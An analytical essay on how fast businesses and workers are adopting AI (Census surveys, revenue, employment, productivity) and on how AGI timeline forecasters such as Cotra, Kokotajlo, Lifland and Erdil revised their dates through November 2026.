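The longest official series on AI adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 firms from a pool of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The survey can show whether AI is spreading to more firms, but the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The new wording immediately raised the figure to about 18%, so that jump was not a sudden burst of adoption.

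*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, includes readings under the new wording. Most US firms are tiny, so a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, also weights each firm by its number of employees. Other surveys differ in their questions and respondents. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals.

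| What the survey counts | Period | Share | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function | November 2025 | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| The same | early October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | average to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
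| People using generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | published February 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | end of 2025 | 5.7% | Todd |

Most of these figures measure how many firms or people use AI at all. A firm where one person occasionally asks a chatbot to edit a letter can count the same as a firm that has automated its accounts. The figure in the last row comes closest to measuring how much work involves AI, and it is by far the lowest. Similarly, Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

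The number of US firms using AI grew by about 40% in the eleven months to October 2026. That is fast for a business technology, but METR's task horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, so adoption is growing more slowly than AI's abilities.

Firms also seem to anticipate their own adoption of AI. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans with their actual use six months later. Firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to rise by more than 25%, but it rose by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. More recent expectations may have been too low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to use AI within six months, and by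 early October the actual figure was above that range.

Comparisons with earlier technologies depend on whether one counts users or hours. A 2024 study of just over 5,000 Americans, by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt University and Harvard, found that 40% of adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan called the paper a "hype case study" because the 40% could include someone who had asked for one limerick in a month (Fortune, 2024). The study estimated that AI assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. PCs were also expensive, whereas anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free. The study is good evidence that people tried generative AI faster than they bought PCs, but not that it changed their work faster.

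### Users and revenue

More than a billion people now use AI. A user count can show that people have access to AI and are curious about it, but it has the same weakness as the 40% figure. Most ChatGPT users, for example, didn't use a much better model that was available to them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried one on any given day.

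Revenue is harder to dismiss, since customers have to think that AI is worth paying for. Todd compares several forecasts of revenue and use with the results:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion a year | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
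| Most of the LEAP panel: work tasks with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning recent sales are scaled up to a full year. The second row is surprising because *AI 2027* generally predicted faster AI progress than happened, but less revenue. Todd may have overestimated revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though the year isn't over and he gave a wide range.

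This revenue weakens one possible argument against the people who shortened their timelines, that AI does well on tests but nobody wants to buy it. It is much weaker evidence of an economic transformation, because $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Revenue also doesn't measure what customers gained. The total includes spending on pilot projects that firms later abandoned, while a firm that saves millions with a cheap subscription adds very little to it.

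### Jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok gives the answers:

| | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increased employment | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| AI decreased employment | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Many more firms were using AI by the second survey, but slightly fewer reported any effect on their workforce. The workforce question would detect widespread job cuts or hiring, but it would miss very large cuts at a few firms because it counts firms rather than jobs. It also can't include companies that never opened because a rival using AI entered the market first.

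According to Todd, AI had not had a large effect on total employment by October 2026. The unemployment rate would show mass displacement, but it is not sensitive enough to show smaller job losses. If AI had put 200,000 Americans out of work and none of them had found another job, the rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher.

Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI can pick up smaller effects, but they depend on the reasons companies give. A company with falling sales might prefer to blame AI, and another might cut jobs because of AI without mentioning it. The counts also exclude people whom companies decided not to hire.

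Radiology shows how long employment can hold up after AI becomes capable of doing an occupation's work. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, predicting that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, that official projections still show the profession growing for decades, and apparently not because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. Derek Thompson adds that their employment and wages are still rising. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

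### How far growth is from transformative

Any effect on productivity so far is probably too small to see in national statistics. Narayanan's slides convert the 2024 study's range for assisted hours into a gain in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. The two ranges imply that AI makes assisted work about 25% more productive:

productivity gain = share of work assisted × gain on that work

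With the more recent figure of 5.7% of tasks, and the same 25%, the gain is

0.057 × 0.25 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%

Over the three years from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, that is less than half a percentage point a year. Growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. A boom would show up in GDP, but an effect of this size can't be reliably detected there. GDP also counts data centre construction as output immediately, whether or not the centres later make anyone more productive, and it leaves out most of what people gain from free chatbots.

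Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

These predictions make it possible to estimate the distance to Cotra's threshold of about 32% a year. Her baseline, an economy that doubles every 25 years, grows by about 2.8%. Suppose AI raises output everywhere by as much as the executives expect, 0.8% over three years, or 0.27 percentage points a year. Growth would then be

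2.81% + 0.27% = 3.08% a year

and the economy would double in about 23 years instead of 25. To reach 32%, AI would have to add about 29 percentage points a year, roughly 110 times as much. That is a little under seven doublings, so the date depends heavily on how often AI's contribution to growth doubles:

| Doubling time of AI's contribution | Growth reaches 32% a year in about |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 2030 |
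| 1 year | 2033 |
| 2 years | 2040 |
| 5 years | 2060 |

This is only an illustration, because it starts from executives' guesses and nobody has shown that AI's contribution to growth doubles at a steady rate. But it shows why a tiny effect today is compatible with very different timelines. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 15% chance that growth would reach her threshold by 2030, which would require AI's contribution to double about every seven months from now on. Her median of 2040 would require a doubling every two years, which is still very fast compared with past technologies but much harder to rule out.

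More use of AI as an assistant can't produce all those doublings. If AI assistance made every task in the economy 25% more productive, output would rise by 25% once, which is less than a single year of growth under Cotra's definition. To sustain growth of 32% a year, AI would have to take over whole jobs or speed up invention, and keep getting better at it every year.

### Could AI cross a threshold first?

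People who expect AGI soon can reply that growth statistics are the wrong evidence, because AI could reach a decisive level of ability while few firms are using it. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* tries to estimate when AI will reach one such threshold, the automated coder, which depends only on what one leading AI company would give up to keep its AI. In that update, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made software engineers at such companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about twenty times. If those companies employ 10,000 engineers between them, that is about one in 17,000 American workers, so even a twentyfold change in their speed would be invisible in national productivity figures.

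The same update estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways, using revenue, task horizons and the speed-up in coding. All three give similar dates, so commercial data can inform a forecast of capability, even if GDP can't yet.

Cotra's own forecast allows for a delay between training and economic transition, because her model estimates when a suitable system will be trained. She told Filan that the transition would come from many copies of the system working throughout the economy, and that the system could exist before those copies were at work. Her lower bar from 2022, the automation of AI research, is close to the threshold in this reply.

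*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. This seems right. Unlike dynamos, which could not design better dynamos, AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Even if that process later sped up a lot, the statistics from the first few years would look just like those for an ordinary technology.

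The slow start does little to settle the argument over timelines, because both sides predicted it. Todd, who had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so did Narayanan and Kapoor and most other forecasters. The slow start is mainly evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment or an economic boom by 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the remaining obstacles are outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving itself. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators and researchers could make testing faster too, which is more useful than asking whether trials are a bottleneck. They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers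 firmly rejected the resulting papers. In his keynote, Narayanan said that no milestone a company might reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The reply about thresholds works well for forecasts of AGI, because a system that matches people across most cognitive work could plausibly exist for a year or more before its effects appeared in the growth figures. The reply works less well for transformative AI. An economy that doubles in two and a half years has to produce far more food, housing, transport and medical care as well as more software, and people have to get permission for the factories and power stations and build them. An AI company could reach its own threshold in 2028, and Cotra's definition could remain unmet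 long afterwards.

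## How forecasters have revised their dates since 2022

If forecasters shortened their timelines by the right amount in 2022, they had no reason to expect to shorten them again. Many have published new dates since then, and these revisions are evidence about whether the 2022 cuts were too small or too large.

### What a change of mind can show

Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 but expects next year's news to raise that to 40%. That person is holding back, because evidence they already expect belongs in today's forecast. For a well-calibrated forecaster, today's probability of an event by a fixed date (p₁) equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow (p₂), weighted by how likely each one is:

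p₁ = E[p₂]

The probability can still move a lot. A forecaster at 30% might be equally likely to go to 45% or to 15% within a year. But a forecaster who keeps revising upwards probably moved too little at first. If they soon take a revision back, it was probably too large.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports raising his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". A change of this size is not very surprising, because a calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% can have up to a 50% chance of reaching 30% at some point. Cotra's change in 2022, from 15% to 35% for transformative AI by 2036, is only slightly more surprising.

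Most forecasters publish medians, which don't follow this rule. A forecaster in 2022 might think that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, with a median ten years away, in 2032. If it hasn't arrived by 2026 and nothing else has changed, the median is still ten years away, in 2036. The forecaster has made no mistake, and the probability of AGI by 2032 has fallen from 50% to 34%. A forecaster whose median stays on the same date may therefore have shortened their timeline. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was in the autumn of 2027 both in December 2022 and in the latest reading, but on this simple model the passing of time alone would have moved it to 2031.

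A short run of revisions in one direction is also weak evidence. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, four in a row will go the same way one time in eight. Ten forecasters who move together do not provide ten separate pieces of evidence, because they read the same reports and one another's blogs.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a statistical test. They measure movement by the square of each change in a probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Because p₁ = E[p₂], expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty:

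E[(p₂ − p₁)²] = p₁(1 − p₁) − E[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Forecasters who keep changing their estimates without becoming more certain are probably reacting to noise, while those who become very certain after hardly changing their estimates are probably overconfident.

Cotra's change in 2022 counts as movement of 0.04, while her uncertainty about 2036 rose from about 0.13 to 0.23. This doesn't show that she updated irrationally, because movement and the reduction in uncertainty have to be equal only on average. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's test requires total movement of more than 2.69 to reject rational updating with 95% confidence from a single history. That would take 68 changes of 20 percentage points, at 0.04 each, and no AI forecaster has published close to that many. Moving too little is even harder to prove, because no single history can show it statistically.

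Histories of dates are even harder to test for over-reaction. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person in some circumstances, because nothing fixes how large a change must be to count as surprising. Medians also lack a fixed scale. When they had enough data, from nearly 300 geopolitical questions and more than 3,000 forecasters, their test found that people moved their forecasts about 20% more than they should have. Those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Mild over-reaction is therefore a reasonable default guess about forecasters, though nobody has shown that it applies to forecasts about AGI.

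### What four years without AGI can show

A forecast also loses credit if it gave a high probability to something that hasn't happened. This test hardly separates Cotra's two forecasts so far, because both made it very likely that 2026 would end without transformative AI, and it will never separate them by much. Her 2020 forecast gave an 85% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036, and her 2022 forecast gave 65%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the result will favour the older forecast by only 1.3 to 1. If it has, the result will favour the newer one by 35% to 15%, or 2.3 to 1.

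The test is harder on forecasts with medians in the next few years, many of which date from 2023. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a LessWrong thread from the spring of that year, records a median for the weakly general question a little over two years away. *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from November 2023, gives three medians for the date when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. They were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 years for Cotra and 40 years for Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. The constant-chance model gives a rough idea of how likely each forecast made the outcome so far:

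| Forecast | Median when made | Chance of no arrival by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, four tests, October 2021 | 2047 | 87% |
| Metaculus, four tests, December 2022 | October 2027 | 57% |
| Metaculus, four tests, spring 2023 | mid-2025 | 32% |
| Kokotajlo, remote jobs, November 2023 | 2027 | 59% |
| Cotra, remote jobs, November 2023 | 2036 | 85% |
| Erdil, remote jobs, November 2023 | 2063 | 95% |

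The absence of a qualifying system favors the October 2021 forecast over the spring 2023 forecast by nearly three to one, but over the December 2022 forecast by only about 1.5 to 1. Even that smaller ratio somewhat overstates the evidence, because apparently nobody has run the strongest models on all four tests. The further shortening in 2023 therefore looks more like an over-reaction than the 2022 shortening does.

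Three years without AGI favor Erdil's forecast over Kokotajlo's by about 1.6 to 1. Evidence about the pace of progress could easily outweigh a ratio that small, and it mostly favors Kokotajlo's. A later commenter on *AI Timelines* judged Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 somewhat too aggressive, but found progress substantially faster than in the future Erdil had described as his median. The commenter's own estimate had moved to roughly seven years, about the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's.

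A run of revisions in the same direction can be good evidence that the first revision was too small, but it doesn't show how many more should follow. In the 2023 thread, one reader fitted a straight line to the Metaculus medians for general AI, which had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. Extrapolating the line gave an AGI date of October 2025. With only the forecasts made since the start of 2022, the rate was 16 years per year and the date was 31 October 2023. But the median started falling more slowly almost at once. At the time it was around 2033, about ten years away, and the latest reading is November 2030.

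### Researchers and the 2026 expert panel

AI researchers barely changed their combined forecast between 2016 and 2022, then changed it sharply a year later. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues put the same question to 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, drawn from a wider set of publications. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 50% date for machines that could do every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

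ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the main public events between the two surveys. If the researchers changed their forecasts only because of those releases, they had given too little weight to PaLM and Minerva, and the forecasters who shortened their timelines in 2022 had reacted earlier to the same trend. That is fairly good evidence that the 2022 change was in the right direction, though it is weakened because ChatGPT also changed what everyone around the researchers was saying. The researchers' answers to the two questions were still 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much weight. A year later, they still badly underestimated progress in mathematics.

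The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answered more careful questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year in which this would happen if it happens at all, and the experts' median answer was 2050. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th percentile of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks that have economic value, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

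The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree by 2100. The other answers apply only within that 80%, so they have to shrink by a fifth to give an overall probability:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall median is therefore in the late 2050s, not 2050. This is only approximate because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast. The date is late partly because the definition requires an AI to beat nearly every professional at nearly everything. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus's general AGI question, which doesn't require this, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

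The superforecasters on the panel gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier median, 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The participants and definitions have changed, so the two sets of dates are not directly comparable. Still, superforecasters, who most firmly resisted the 2022 cuts to timelines, no longer expect AGI later than the experts do.

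The panel's views also shifted among people who answered the same question twice. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters, nine months apart, how much AI will have changed society by 2040. They answered on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of them moved by less than one level, so the increase came from many small changes rather than a few large ones.

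One of the panel's nearer dates already looks too late. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. METR's November results suggest that the best public models are already at roughly that level. That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but at the current pace this would shift the date by less than four months. The experts' forecast, then seven months old, was probably more than three years too late. Their AGI date isn't necessarily off by as much, because it depends on many kinds of work besides software.

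### How Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo moved

In the 2023 discussion, Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or 2036, for AI that *could* do nearly every remote job. Her 2022 median for transformative AI was 2040. The change from 2040 to 2036 may not be a revision, since AI with that ability might exist several years before the economy was growing ten times faster.

Cotra's revisions in 2026 are clearer. In March she conceded that her January forecast for software was too low, and guessed instead that by the end of the year agents would reach a time horizon of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's. If METR's November figure of about 40 hours holds, she corrected too far. Her new guess may still prove right on some kinds of task, though she had doubted that METR could build tests long enough to check.

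On 6 November, after METR had published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that, taken naively, it points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That 2027 date should not be read as her median forecast. But she now takes arrival within a year or so seriously, so by her own later judgment her ten-year revision in 2022 looks too small.

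Erdil has moved his date by more years than either of the others, though he is still the most sceptical. By November 2026, when he was working at Google DeepMind, his median for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Three years earlier, his median for remote jobs alone was about 2063. Full automation presumably includes physical work, which probably makes it a harder standard, so he has brought his date forward by at least 23 years.

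Erdil's remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo is mostly about the chance of a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI research so effectively that progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not within the next three years. Erdil gives it 10–20%, because he thinks there is too little evidence that the feedback would continue through many rounds before stopping. He still expects AI to keep advancing, and for 2027 he predicts AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

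### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their dates in public more often than almost anyone else. Their medians were already later than 2027 when their group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The dates moved later still during that year and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures gave the first two sets of medians for an automated coder in its April 2026 update, and the third comes from *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*:

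| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts with similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Besiroglu was among the exceptions. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

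Forecasters had decent reasons to push their dates back in 2025. At the start of that year, Greenblatt thought it plausible that progress would be very fast and that agents might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Redwood Research estimated that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. After that, lowering the odds of the fastest scenarios was sensible. In hindsight, though, progress that year was moderately fast, and the forecasters who pushed their dates back the most had treated it as slow.

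The April reversal had several causes besides METR's horizons. Annualised revenue from Anthropic's coding agent had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies whom Kokotajlo and Lifland respected also kept predicting, in private and in public, that AI would soon automate their research. AI Futures gave these predictions some weight, though only a little, because it would be a good reason for doubt if nobody inside the companies expected such automation by 2029.

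A median is a poor summary of Lifland's forecast. In August he gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. His two-year shift since December was small compared with that range. Kokotajlo, by contrast, gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030. When a reader asked how much a year of data should narrow such forecasts, the AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty should fall on average, as Augenblick and Rabin's result requires. But it could rise if AGI came to look further off, because the probability would then spread over more years.

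The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, which is a higher bar than the automated coder. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline, gave the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the November update, the group also put a 35–65% chance on AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

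Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as meaning that AI is already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
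| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

These methods all draw on about a year of evidence from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. February 2027 is the least believable entry. When the group required the model to also match a slower speed-up in May, it predicted a later date.

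The same model had poorly predicted the event that prompted the revision. In August, even under its most aggressive version, the chance that progress would be running at least 1.7 times faster by November was less than 4%. A surprise like that should make people doubt the measurement as well as the model. If METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, someone who truly believed the 4% figure should raise it to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was probably wrong, which is reasonable if they had never trusted it to within a few percentage points. They called their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary, and said they had published quickly and might have made errors.

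### Who changed their minds in November, and who didn't

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030. Besides METR's findings, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. His main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI solved famous problems without showing that it could ask deep questions or invent new fields. That limitation matters a great deal to mathematicians because they want to understand things, but AI companies mostly want a training recipe that works better, and anyone can measure whether it does.

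The analogy is good for parts of AI research but less convincing for choosing which expensive experiments to run, because an error may take weeks and a lot of computing to discover. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities that people use at work, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. He shortened his timeline because he decided that AI research needs those abilities less than other jobs do, which is close to the reason Cotra gave in 2022 for lowering her bar.

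Paul Christiano, who once put the chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Mowshowitz is a little more cautious than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility. He thinks people revised their forecasts in the right direction, but that many should have done so months earlier.

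In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model in 2023, made a strong revision towards an early date for fully automated AI research, but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of progress without extra computing contradicts economists who had expected a shortage of chips to cancel most of the benefit of faster labour. The shortage could still limit progress later, when researchers' work has sped up much more, and Davidson had always found this version of the objection more plausible.

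Karthik Tadepalli changed his mind in the other direction, growing less comfortable with an explainer he had written that largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues first that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which doesn't show whether an automated researcher would soon master everything else. People with long timelines mostly doubt that second step because they think AI will need data from outside AI research that is slow to collect, and METR's report gives them no reason to stop doubting it.

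Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Any company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more computing for experiments. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth rate of experimental computing would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

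Tadepalli's third argument concerns the size of the speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, well below the twelve times in the staff polls, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the current models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast.

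This is a strong objection to the twelvefold figure, but it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be only slightly higher than the survey implies. On balance, the objection makes 2027 look too early as a central estimate for superintelligence, but it adds little support for a date in the 2050s.

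Tadepalli also calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric", since calibrated forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update. The FutureSearch article had made the same point about good forecasters in April, and its writer admitted, "I kind of feel like I know what direction I'm going to update next". Most published revisions since then have moved forecast dates for AGI earlier. This could be because forecasters kept updating too little, or because they belong to a small community whose members keep persuading one another.

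Someone can accept the direction of all these revisions without accepting the dates. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go, and the sceptics of November 2026 mostly dispute the claims about speed and extent. Similarly, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected rapid progress but gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, the date Anthropic had predicted.

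The November revisions also rest on unusually little public evidence. Even Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, had not seen METR's report without Anthropic's redactions. She notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. Nearly everyone who shortened their timeline that month was reacting to this same report, so their agreement adds little evidence. If METR has misjudged what happened at one company, many of these forecasters will have to push their dates back.
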